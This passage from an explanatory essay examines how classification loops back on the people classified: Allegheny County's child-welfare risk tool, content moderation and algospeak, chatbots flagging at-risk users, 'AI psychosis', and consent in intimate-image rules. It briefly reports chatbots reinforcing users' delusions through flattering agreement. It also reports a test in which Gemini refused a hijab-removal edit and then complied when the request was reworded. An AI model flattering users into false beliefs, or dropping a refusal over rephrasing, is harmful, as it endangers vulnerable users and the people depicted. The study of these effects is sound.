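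The proxy has also changed. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017) describes an early version of the model that predicted further reports about a child as well as removal. The model no longer predicts both outcomes, but that change did not affect what the county means by neglect.

### The county's case and the ACLU's audit

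Screeners could look up the same records before 2016. But according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they had little guidance on how to weigh them, and the county could not check whether they had read them. Screeners also did not find out what later happened to the families. Erin Dalton, director of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, told reporters that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", NCJA reports. The department also points to outside evaluations and to an ethical review that approved the tool, mainly because it was more accurate than the earlier approach.

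The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, audited a version that was in use in 2021. Its paper *The Devil is in the Details* argues that choices which look technical are policy decisions. One such choice is to show only the highest score in a household. Suppose a caller reports neglect of a five-year-old who scores 5, and the child has a 10-year-old brother who scores 10 and a 15-year-old sister who scores 18. The screener will see a high-risk family. On the older records used to test the model, this rule would have marked 33% of Black households as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Differences in the number of children did not account for the gap.

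The ACLU also objects that some records can count against a family permanently, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail or a member of the household has ever qualified for certain public benefits. When the auditors retrained the model without these inputs, its ability to rank cases hardly changed, going from 0.739 to 0.737 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

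In the audit's data, 97% of households with a Black member had at least one such marker from public benefits, compared with 80% of other households. Families who pay for private treatment have no comparable records. Politicians in the 1970s insisted that child abuse was not a poverty problem, but the model relies on records that poor families are much more likely to have.

### What happened to decisions in Allegheny County

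Rittenhouse and colleagues tested whether the tool widened or narrowed racial gaps in the county's decisions. They compared about 80,000 reports from before and after its introduction, nearly all alleging neglect or similar problems. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. Afterwards, this gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap shrank by 3.1 points.

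The gap in removals within three months of a report fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. To check whether another reform was responsible, the researchers used the abuse allegations that the county always investigates as a comparison group, and got similar results. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where investigation is the default. Screeners also differed less from one another after the county began using the tool.

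The ACLU compared the labels that the tool would give to Black households and to other households, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared what the county did with the tool and without it. Both sets of findings can be true, because a tool can mark more Black families as high risk and still narrow the gap if screeners working alone treated similar families even less equally. The before-and-after comparison is more useful to a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool, but it does not address the objection that a family cannot escape an old record.

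Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, were on the team that built the tool. A more important limitation is that the study measures mistakes by later removals, which are also what the tool predicts. A "false negative", for instance, is a child whom the county did not investigate and later removed. The study finds fewer mistakes for both Black and White children, but this is not independent evidence that children were safer. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a randomised study by Grimon and Mills that measures children's safety more directly. In another child protection system, giving workers access to a similar score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries.

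### How often caseworkers follow a score

A score hidden from families can change them only through what the institution does, so it matters whether staff act on it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which had introduced a similar tool. Teams discussed 207 reports and, for a random share of them, could look up the score after reaching an initial view.

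Caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with them and ignored mid-range scores, which one caseworker called "useless". When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, saying that the model relied too much on a family's history or that its data could not show that a parent had recently stopped taking medication. High scores changed only two decisions, and the researchers found no statistical association between scores and decisions. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them and the tool was new, so they might behave differently after several years.

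*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a natural experiment in a large county in the western United States. For technical reasons, screening teams could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan analysed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each concerning one child in one report, and concluded that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports and more likely to choose a less intrusive form of assessment. The effects were small and faded over time.

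The direction of the effect is less certain than its size. According to one passage of the paper, low-risk reports became more likely, not less, to lead to an investigation. The researchers also could not tell which decisions made before the tool was introduced came from morning meetings, so they could not fully check whether the morning and afternoon teams' decisions had already been diverging.

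Allegheny's tool probably had a clearer effect because its default is harder to override. A supervisor there has to approve closing a high-risk case, whereas a caseworker in Douglas County could disregard a score of 19 by giving colleagues a reason. Even so, Allegheny's screeners do not follow the tool blindly. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention an earlier study of a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. It found that screeners were less likely to follow recommendations based on those scores.

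### Whether families have changed

The evidence from Allegheny shows that a classification changed which families the county investigated and whose children it removed. An investigation or a removal must affect a family deeply. But none of these studies followed parents to see whether their behavior changed or whether they came to fit the classification better or worse, so the first condition of the three-part test remains unproven.

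Parents can hardly respond to the score itself, because families and their lawyers are not allowed to know it, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center. In WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents, says she worries about fighting something she can't see. The ACLU adds that many families may not even know that the county uses a tool. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that Larimer County in Colorado planned to show families their scores, because a manager there thought it unethical not to, while Oregon kept its scores from them. Comparing two such places could show whether knowing the score changes what parents do.

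Parents may still respond to a classification they only suspect. Washington (2026), in *Calculated Risks*, interviewed 12 Black parents in New York City, three times each, about a different model that had classified them as high risk. They could not see the decisions made with the model, but they described "feeling" its effects in the services they had to accept and in how caseworkers treated them. Several said that being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing, which would give some parents a reason to welcome the label. This is evidence that a hidden classification can become part of how parents understand their dealings with the state. With 12 people and no comparison group, the study can't show how common this is, or how much of it parents would have felt if caseworkers had not used a model.

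Some parents might also avoid public services to keep their records clean. The Allegheny tool's design makes this a reasonable worry, because a mother who gets help for depression from a public clinic creates a record that she would not have if she went without help. If many parents avoided services, low scores would become less reassuring, because some would belong to families with untreated problems. The incentive is weaker for parents with old records that never expire, since avoiding services now will not erase them. None of the studies of Allegheny, Douglas County, the western county or New York measured whether parents avoid services, so this link is only plausible. Researchers would also have to separate fear of the score from the much older fear that asking for help might lead to losing one's children.

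### Whether the records and the category have changed

Screening decisions do shape the records a model could learn from. The county does not find out what an investigation would have led to when it closes a case, and investigating makes a removal more likely to enter the data, whatever the child's situation was at the start. The ACLU calls this a feedback loop because the tool helps produce the outcome that people then use to judge it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool changed the pattern of removals, which supports this part of the argument.

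It is less clear that the tool has learned from its own effects. The ACLU examined data that closely matched the training data for the tool's second version. Those data covered reports from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed, and the two-year follow-up periods overlapped with its first few months at most. The second version therefore learned almost entirely from decisions that people had made without the tool. A model trained on reports from after 2016 would learn from removals that its predecessor had influenced. This would not necessarily widen racial gaps, because the tool seems to have narrowed the gap in removals, but it would make it harder to tell whether the model was predicting danger or the county's reaction to earlier scores.

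To complete the loop, staff would have to change what they mean by neglect. Pennsylvania broadened the related legal category of child abuse in 2014, two years before the tool was introduced, and required more people to report it. These changes followed the conviction of Jerry Sandusky, a university football coach, for sexually abusing boys. According to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, Dalton said years later that the county was still feeling the effects of the laws passed after that case. A rise in reports after 2016 would therefore be poor evidence that the tool had changed anyone's idea of abuse or neglect.

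The transcripts from Douglas County suggest that staff there kept their own idea of neglect and used it to judge the scores. In one case, a caseworker argued that a score of 19 was too high because the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. The team closed the case.

In Allegheny, the category's meaning could shift without anyone rewriting its definition. If the default sends investigators mainly to families with long public records, investigators may come to see a long record as typical of neglectful parents, even though they never see a score. That would change the stereotype, which Tsou counts as part of a category's content. None of these studies tested this, but a county could do so by asking staff to judge the same written allegations, without scores, before it introduces a tool and again a few years later.

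## Harm: moderated speech and users flagged as at risk

Unlike child abuse, "harm" has no legal definition in most of the places where AI systems apply it, so each company writes its own. Companies mainly use the word for messages, such as threats or posts that encourage self-harm. Chatbot companies have also begun to classify users, looking for those who may be suicidal, deluded, too attached to the chatbot or too young for it.

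### How safety taxonomies divide up harm

A safety taxonomy is a list of defined kinds of harm that developers use to train classifiers, test models or write rules for users. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, compared 17 of them, containing 174 categories in all. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has only four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, has 14, including defamation, false information about elections, and specialised medical or legal advice. A chatbot's damaging lie about a living person is therefore harmful according to Llama Guard's list but may not fit any category in Azure's.

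Egal and Taskin also sorted the definitions by what they describe. Of the 144 clear enough to sort, 104 describe what a model produces, 25 describe what a user intends, and only 15 describe the user's own condition or the effect on the user. In ten of those 15, the AI system itself causes the harm, for example when a child becomes emotionally dependent on it. None covers harm that another person is doing to the user. Several lists mention child abuse, but as something a model must not encourage or help with. If a girl asks for help with her homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend got angry, no category fits her message.

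In August 2026, Egal and Taskin tried five invented conversations of this sort on six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies included the open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, but they did worse when a child mentioned trouble at home in passing. The sample is small, and Egal and Taskin didn't test a chatbot whose developers had included the missing category, so its absence may not explain the weak replies. A definition that refers to a model's responses also doesn't always restrict a classifier to them. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, describe Llama Guard as classifying users' inputs too.

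Social media rules vary just as much. Mazzoni and Failla point out that research datasets define hate, abuse, offence and toxicity differently, and that one platform may allow what another bans. One dataset they used divides Facebook's hate speech policy alone into 41 labels, and they had to leave out 175 sentences that came under more than one label.

Platforms define "harm" differently, so someone who posts on three of them faces three definitions, and large numbers of people are less likely to change in the same way. A company that adopts a longer list of harms may also find more harm the next day, even though nobody has started writing differently. Companies sometimes change their rules for political or business reasons. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) notes that Meta announced major changes in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, including much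 less automated detection. Such a change is not looping, because users' responses to the old rules did not cause it.

### How people write when platforms restrict their words

Some of the best evidence that restrictions change how people write predates today's language models. In 2012, Instagram blocked searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. For a 2016 paper, *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found that users had adopted altered spellings of the restricted tags, and that these spellings became more complex over time. Communities using the altered tags showed 15–30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts expressed more self-harm and vulnerability.

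The tags people misspelled were the ones Instagram had restricted, so they were very likely responding to the restrictions. This makes the study good evidence for the first condition of the three-part test, that people change because of the classification. The increase in participation is harder to interpret. The restrictions may have made these communities more active, or they may only have driven away the less committed members.

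People now call wording of this kind "algospeak". *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports on 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese-owned video apps. Researchers found coded terms in 11.05% of them, which is a minimum because they can only count codes they recognise. Algospeak also occurs in Italian and Arabic, as Khan, Gugliotta and colleagues discuss in *A New Semantic Artifact Based Framework for Studying and Documenting Algospeak*.

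The best-known English example is "unalive", meaning to kill or to die by suicide. The linguist Adam Aleksic told The 21st Show, a public radio programme in Illinois, that the word goes back to a Spider-Man meme from 2013. Aleksic says people who discussed mental health on TikTok later adopted it because the app suppresses videos that contain "kill". On this account, moderation helped spread a word that already existed.

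"Unalive" has since moved into ordinary speech. In 2024, a placard at the Museum of Pop Culture in Seattle said that the singer Kurt Cobain had "un-alived himself". Emily Litman, who teaches English as a second language in Jersey City, has heard pupils complain that they feel "so unalive" when an adult takes away their phones. People used the word in both places even though no classifier was checking what they wrote or said. The same may be happening on platforms with human moderators. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* reports that moderators at Tellmi, a mental health app, had let through a harmless post containing a coded term, and warns that censoring common words for mental health problems can make the substitutes normal.

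But people also avoid painful words when no machine is involved. *Words Left Unspoken*, a study of people supporting someone who had survived a suicide attempt, describes some who never used the word "suicide" and attributes this to the stigma attached to it. Some people who say "unalive" may want to be gentle, and others may be joking, so we can't infer from the word's popularity how much of the change is due to moderation.

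In *Insights into Algospeak and Sensitive Language on TikTok*, Blažević and Žuvela Blažević (2025) found that true-crime accounts disguised words for violent crimes more often and more cryptically than verified news outlets did. TikTok says in its guidelines that it does not remove graphic material that is educational or in a documentary format. The true-crime creators may be protecting themselves against a rule that would not apply to them, or they may have found that TikTok treats them more harshly than it treats news outlets. News outlets may also prefer standard English.

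Outsiders cannot easily decide between these explanations. According to an interview published by the University of Illinois, no public statistics show which communities' posts TikTok is most likely to remove or suppress. Users may not know which explanation is right either. Blackwell cites research showing that many people first learn of a platform's rules when they break one, often by accident. They are responding to their own ideas about how the system works, like the job applicants who guessed at an algorithm's criteria.

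Such guesses can hurt even people with nothing harmful to say. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, a paper on online harm reduction, describes coded language as a way to resist moderation that users consider unjust. It adds that the code can make a message so unclear that the people who need the information can't find or understand it.

### Whether the concept moved or only its signs

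If a word list misses a new expression, the simplest remedy is to add it. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* adapted word lists from earlier studies by adding slang and coded terms, including "unalive", and adjusting entries that caused false alarms because they also had innocent uses. The revised lists were still used to find references to suicide, so the category stayed the same and only the proxy changed, much like when the school district switched from logins to quiz results.

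A classifier that learns from examples can also become less accurate when people change how they use a word. Suppose "unalive" appeared in many of the suicidal posts used to train a model, so the model learned to treat the word as a sign of risk. When pupils start using it to complain about losing their phones, it becomes a much weaker sign and the model makes more mistakes, although the meaning of suicide has not changed. In the mathematical theory, this is a shift in the link between sign and outcome.

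The case that the category itself has changed is stronger for content that promotes eating disorders. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) argues that what counts as explicitly promoting eating disorders changes rapidly, because communities keep developing new language, sounds and images. Something once innocent can take on a pro-eating-disorder meaning after a cultural event. Moderators must then revise their idea of a typical example, which changes the content of the category.

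This still does not demonstrate a loop. The paper proposes a new kind of dataset and does not measure how many of the changes are responses to moderation and how many are fashion. More basically, whether a concept has changed can depend on how abstractly someone defined it. A category defined as "videos that use these symbols" changes whenever the symbols do, while one defined as "videos that encourage disordered eating" may not have changed at all.

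### Concept creep and the effect of rarity

The meaning of harm can also widen when nobody is trying to avoid a label. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology had expanded six of its concepts over several decades: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. In what he called horizontal creep, a concept extends to new kinds of cases, as when "bullying", once mainly a term for what children did at school, came to include adults' behaviour at work. In vertical creep, a concept extends to milder cases, as when "trauma" came to include less extreme events.

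This growth began long before AI systems moderated posts, so a recent rise in what people call harmful may just continue it. Haslam's argument is also about how the concepts have changed, and doesn't require the people they describe to have changed first. The widening of "child abuse" to include sexual abuse, which campaigners did much to bring about, is a similar case.

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested one way a concept can widen. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For others, this share gradually fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. They still did so when the researchers told them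 to be consistent and offered them money for it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

The researchers got similar results with judgements closer to a moderator's. As threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800 faces, people began to see more of the harmless ones as threatening. In another experiment, participants acting as an ethics committee judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

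The effect seems to depend on whether people learn of their mistakes. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot experiment and told some participants after each answer whether it was right. With this feedback, people became more reluctant to call a dot blue when blue dots were rare, which reversed the original effect.

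These findings suggest how a classifier might indirectly widen the concept of harassment. If it removes nearly all the vicious posts, users will mostly see milder ones and may start reporting posts they would once have ignored. Annotators who see the same filtered posts may label more of them as harassment. Engineers may then train the next model on those labels, and it would learn the broader concept too.

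Every step is plausible, but any could fail. Human reviewers often see only the posts a classifier refers to them, so harassment may be common in their queue even if it is rare on the platform. Supervisors may also correct reviewers' judgments, and the later experiment suggests that such correction would counteract the effect. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, and there is no good evidence so far that AI moderation has widened anyone's concept of harm.

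A fixed model that scores each post separately can't react to rarity as people do, because it has no memory of previous posts. A model that also receives earlier cases might react to it. Mazzoni and Failla tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read text and return a choice or a score. In some tests, they also supplied the five most similar earlier posts and the decisions on them. These examples often changed how readily Laya labelled posts as violations, without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

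The line a model draws can therefore depend on the examples it is given, but the researchers did not vary how rare harmful posts were over time. Mazzoni and Failla also cite earlier research on language models that were biased towards the most common label among their examples. That bias would have the opposite effect to the one in the dot experiment, because a model that saw fewer harmful examples would call fewer posts harmful.

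### From harmful messages to users at risk

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The figures are over a year old, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change them considerably because such conversations are rare.

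Experts do not always agree on how a chatbot should respond to these users. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether its models' responses were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another in 71–77% of cases. This suggests that a classifier for good and bad responses has no fully settled standard to learn from. The figure does not measure how well clinicians would agree on which users were ill.

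Rarity also makes it hard to act on a flag. Suppose 70 out of every 100,000 users are losing touch with reality, and a classifier catches 63 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other users, or about 1,000 people. Roughly 94 out of every 100 flagged users would not have the problem. Egal and Taskin raise the same difficulty about children, who often say things like "my dad yelled at me" when nothing is seriously wrong. A system sensitive enough to catch real disclosures would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints.

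Looking at messages one by one may also be a mistake. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and break no rule, but together the answers may make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. A classifier would need the conversation history to notice this. Even then, it could not tell whether an increasingly isolated user is withdrawing because of the chatbot or turning to it because of loneliness. The researchers warn against inferring a diagnosis from conversation alone.

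Age is a simpler target than distress or dependence because being classified can't change how old someone is. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signs such as the age of the account and the times of day when the person is active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its settings for teenagers, which adults can remove by verifying their age. People might change their habits to look older, which would make the signs less reliable but leave their age the same. By contrast, if a chatbot treats someone as too attached to it, that person might feel ashamed, use it less or become lonelier, and any of these could change the condition that the company wanted to detect.

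### Whether labelling users produces its own evidence

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that companies and regulators treat people who have long, personal conversations with chatbots as confused without first showing that they are. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, many of these users know what a chatbot is. Some, including many neurodivergent people, find that talking to one suits the way they think, because they don't have to read facial expressions or hide their own way of communicating.

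Bye and Kuhlmann cite Hacking and describe a loop that starts when institutions class this kind of use as abnormal. Users learn to keep quiet about it. Companies also make such use harder, for example by reminding users to take a break or passing sensitive messages to a different model. Researchers then see few people who benefit from using chatbots this way. They take this as evidence that such use is marginal or unhealthy, and designers discourage it further. If a user objects, people can treat the objection as another sign of confusion.

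Bye and Kuhlmann's main example is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many said they had lost something that mattered to them. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, others took these protests as evidence of dangerous dependency instead of listening to users' accounts of their own experience. The example supports their claim that a label can discredit the people it describes. It gives less support to the claim that users keep quiet, since the protests were loud and public.

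Users' silence hides the evidence that might lead anyone to revise the category, so it stays as it was, whereas the category of multiple personality was eventually revised. By the three-part test, this is classificatory feedback without looping. It could do more damage than looping, because nobody has a reason to correct a category that never seems to fail.

Bye and Kuhlmann describe their argument as theoretical and structural, and rely on other people's research for evidence of self-censorship. For instance, they cite experiments in which people who used AI expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and were right. Such judgments give people a reason to hide their AI use, but the experiments don't show how many people are hiding long conversations with chatbots, or whether those conversations do them good.

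The opposing case starts from people who have been harmed. Bye and Kuhlmann do not dispute these harms and list many, including dependence, worsening delusions and the death of a child after sustained use of a chatbot. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* how a conversation could make delusions worse. Training rewards chatbots for responses that human raters like, and people tend to like agreement, so a chatbot may support a suspicious user's beliefs. The user becomes more convinced and expresses the beliefs more strongly, which leads the chatbot to support them more strongly too.

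Two of the researchers are clinicians in Britain who have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The team also simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, with one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that such a spiral can occur between models, but no real user took part, and the researchers had instructed both copies to adopt particular personalities, some of them paranoid or likely to encourage paranoia. The clinicians' cases are more relevant because they involve real patients, although they can't show that a chatbot caused anyone's illness.

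Dohnány and colleagues also think that current filters catch only the most obvious dangers, such as open talk of suicide, and miss beliefs that grow gradually. If so, companies may be overlooking many people who need help. Bye and Kuhlmann worry instead that companies treat too many people as ill. Both could be right, since a system could miss most users with developing delusions while annoying or shaming many others who are well.

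The two papers disagree about how to treat a user about whom little is known. The answer depends on how many people long conversations help, how many they harm, and how well anyone can tell these groups apart, and neither paper can provide those numbers. Dohnány and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people easier to influence. In one study they cite, people's views of a chatbot's intelligence predicted changes in their beliefs better than their views of its consciousness did. This supports Bye and Kuhlmann's objection to treating anthropomorphism itself as the danger. Bye and Kuhlmann propose long-term comparisons of chatbots with and without continuity between conversations, which could show whether the discouraged kind of use helps or harms people.

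### "AI psychosis" as a test case

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases in which a chatbot seems to have played a part. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use it as a descriptive label and say they are not proposing a new diagnosis. They mention two Canadian men whose cases were reported in the media. One, aged 26, developed delusions about living in a simulation after months of intensive exchanges with ChatGPT and had to go to hospital. The other, aged 47, became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory, which the chatbot kept praising. Hudon and Stip do not claim that the chatbot caused either man's beliefs.

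When the psychiatrist John Torous began reading about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients at his clinic in Boston, but it never came. In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous says that people now use the label whenever AI is involved at all, which makes it harder to recognise any cases that AI really did cause. With two co-authors, he proposed in *The Lancet* to distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play:

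- Catalyst: it triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness.
- Amplifier: it makes existing symptoms worse, for example when a fake romance keeps a patient awake all night.
- Co-author: it develops a story with the user that encourages risky acts. In 2021, a chatbot encouraged a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen.
- Object: it becomes what the delusion is about, as when someone believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers.

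Torous considers the first role very rare and the other three more common. The distinction affects treatment. If someone who is developing schizophrenia has delusions about a chatbot, taking the chatbot away will probably not stop the illness. But if chatbot use is keeping a previously stable patient awake, stopping it at night might help a great deal.

The typology revises the content of a category, which is the third condition for looping. But Torous attributes the revision to people having applied the label to different things, not to patients having changed in response to it, so it does not yet show the feedback that a loop requires. The label had spread much as Haslam's concepts did, through the press and without any AI system assigning it to anyone.

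Multiple personality also owed much to the popular media, and the number of patients grew after *Sybil*. Torous reports no comparable growth for "AI psychosis". He says his field generally agrees that people are not coming to hospital saying that AI caused their problems. This is consistent with the few cases the two British clinicians saw, and it suggests that "AI psychosis" had not yet become a common way for patients to understand themselves.

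Doctors could see more or fewer cases of "AI psychosis" even if chatbots were affecting people's minds exactly as before. They would see more if patients came to prefer blaming a chatbot for their illness because it is less painful than blaming a family history of schizophrenia. But patients might also stop telling doctors about their conversations with chatbots because they fear the label, as Hacking thought patients had once stopped reporting voices, and doctors would then see fewer cases.

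## Consent: a category that images and messages do not show

A moderator can usually recognise a threat from its wording, and even a coded reference to suicide gives a classifier something to learn from. Consent is harder because much of the evidence lies outside the post. Suppose a woman sends her boyfriend a photograph of herself in her underwear. A month later they separate and he puts it on Instagram. The file would be the same if she had agreed to this, because her consent depends on what happened between them.

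When a woman sends a man a picture of herself, their messages might help show whether she agreed to his sharing it, but less than one would expect. "Here's the one you wanted" shows that she was happy for him to have the picture, but doesn't give him permission to show it to anyone else. She may have given that permission in person, or given it in writing and withdrawn it on the phone. A language model will guess better if it reads the whole conversation than if it sees only the picture, and a more capable model will do better still. But no model can read a conversation that left no record, so companies rely on proxies such as account settings, reports and nudity.

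In July 2026, Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness in their pictures. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), the feature was on by default for public accounts, and Meta did not notify the people whose faces others used. Meta removed it three days after the launch. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) describes the dispute as one over whether people should have to opt out or companies should ask first. Someone who made her account public years ago had agreed to let strangers see her photographs, but Meta treated that account setting as agreement to a feature that did not exist when she chose it.

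Mishra and Dash (2026), in *Deepfakes and the crisis of digital consent*, argue that platforms and regulators, rather than individual agreement, now determine digital consent by enabling or blocking content. This is a fair description of what decides where a picture goes, but it is less convincing as a claim about consent itself. Critics of Muse Image complained that nobody had asked the account holders, which they could do only because they still distinguished agreeing from having a public account.

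### The Oversight Board's case

Meta looks for signs that the person in an intimate image did not consent. In 2026, the Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts, decided a case in which the person depicted had stayed silent. The decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, concerns an eight-second video that an Instagram user posted in September 2025. The video showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames.

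The next day, one of Meta's automated systems flagged the post as content that may harm individuals and is likely to spread widely, but Meta did not prioritise it for human review. Two users then reported it as pornography and one of them appealed, again without getting a review. That user told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had not consented and had already closed her account.

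When the Board took up the case, Meta's specialists finally looked at the video and decided to leave it up for adults only. Meta's policy bans an intimate image as non-consensual if it meets three conditions:

1. It is non-commercial and comes from a private setting.
2. The person is nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity, or in a sexually suggestive pose. AI-generated images count.
3. There is a signal that the person did not consent. This can be a vengeful caption or comment, an independent source such as the police or the media, or a report from the person depicted or someone with the same name.

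Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video, and that the video would have broken the rule if she had. The outcome for the same video therefore depended on a report from the woman, who no longer had an account.

A report is fairly good evidence that the woman in a video did not consent, but the absence of a report is poor evidence that she did. Imagine 100 sexualised videos, 40 of which show women who never agreed. If ten of those women find and report their videos, and Meta removes them, a third of the remaining 90 are still non-consensual. Media reports are even less help to people who aren't famous. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, pointed out in a comment to the Board that AI impersonation often targets private individuals in private networks, where no public record exists, and that a lack of media coverage is not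 evidence of consent.

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It reasoned that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default", and recommended that Meta add a new signal to the third condition: context showing that a post is an AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person. In 2024 the Board had asked Meta to go further and treat AI generation or manipulation of sexual content as a signal in itself. Meta had since added AI-generated images to its definition of intimate imagery, but still required separate evidence that the person had not consented.

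Under the narrower rule, the woman would not need to complain, but someone would still have to establish that she exists. The Board suggests looking at captions, page titles and comments. The person who posts a video controls much of this context, and could leave out the woman's name and write that the video is AI-generated. Under the Board's proposal, that disclosure may support the conclusion that the video shows nobody real, if the context contains no signs of impersonation. The Board therefore also wants users to be able to name friends or relatives who can report on their behalf. Meta generally does not accept reports from third parties because it cannot check whether they are authorised, and it fears removing pictures that consenting adults chose to share. The Board has accepted that a presumption against consent would occasionally lead to such removals, but considers the harm of leaving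 up images shared without consent much more serious.

The Board wants Meta to change the signs it uses to recognise a lack of consent, on the grounds that new tools have made impersonation easy. None of this amounts to looping, because the Board does not argue that people changed in response to how Meta had classified them.

### Images of clothed women

Meta's second condition limits the rule to images that are sexual or show a certain amount of the body. Hera Hussain, the founder of Chayn, a non-profit working on gender-based violence, disagrees with this limit. "The image does not have to be nude for it to be harmful," she says in *It's not just about nudity warns actress*.

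Her argument draws on Chayn's *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026). Researchers interviewed 64 people for it, including 32 survivors of image-based abuse. The interviewees were from Pakistan or its diaspora, or had expert knowledge of the problem. The images they described as dangerous included pictures of a woman dancing at a party, sitting beside a male classmate, or showing her hair. For a transgender woman, a picture from before her transition could be as dangerous as a sexually explicit one. Survivors described job losses, forced marriages and violence from relatives after such pictures spread. Chayn wants platforms to remove images because the person shown did not consent, whatever the images show. Chayn extends the argument to legislation and to other countries in *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws*, published by Tech Policy Press, with the example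 of a British woman whose stalker posted her ordinary selfies.

The interviews are strong evidence that nudity is a poor proxy for harm in the communities Chayn studied, though they can't show how common such abuse is. Chatbots seem to rely on a similar proxy when they edit pictures. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test in which ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab on request but would not remove her dress. Gemini at first declined to remove the hijab, saying it needed the person's consent, but when the reporter asked for her to look more "western", it produced a picture of her with her hair uncovered. The woman was not real, so nobody could have given or withheld consent, but the test does show which edits these systems refuse, and that a refusal can mention consent without depending on it.

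A model could learn that an uncovered head matters to many women. Meta says it plans to use more advanced AI that can adapt to cultural nuance, which should help the company recognise a wider range of dangerous pictures. But the AI still could not tell from a wedding photograph whether the woman dancing in it had agreed to its publication. A classifier can detect nudity before anybody complains. If Chayn's test replaced nudity altogether, platforms would depend even more on complaints, which often come after the damage. They would also need exceptions for news, since a politician might not consent to the publication of a photograph that shows him taking a bribe.

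### How consent could loop

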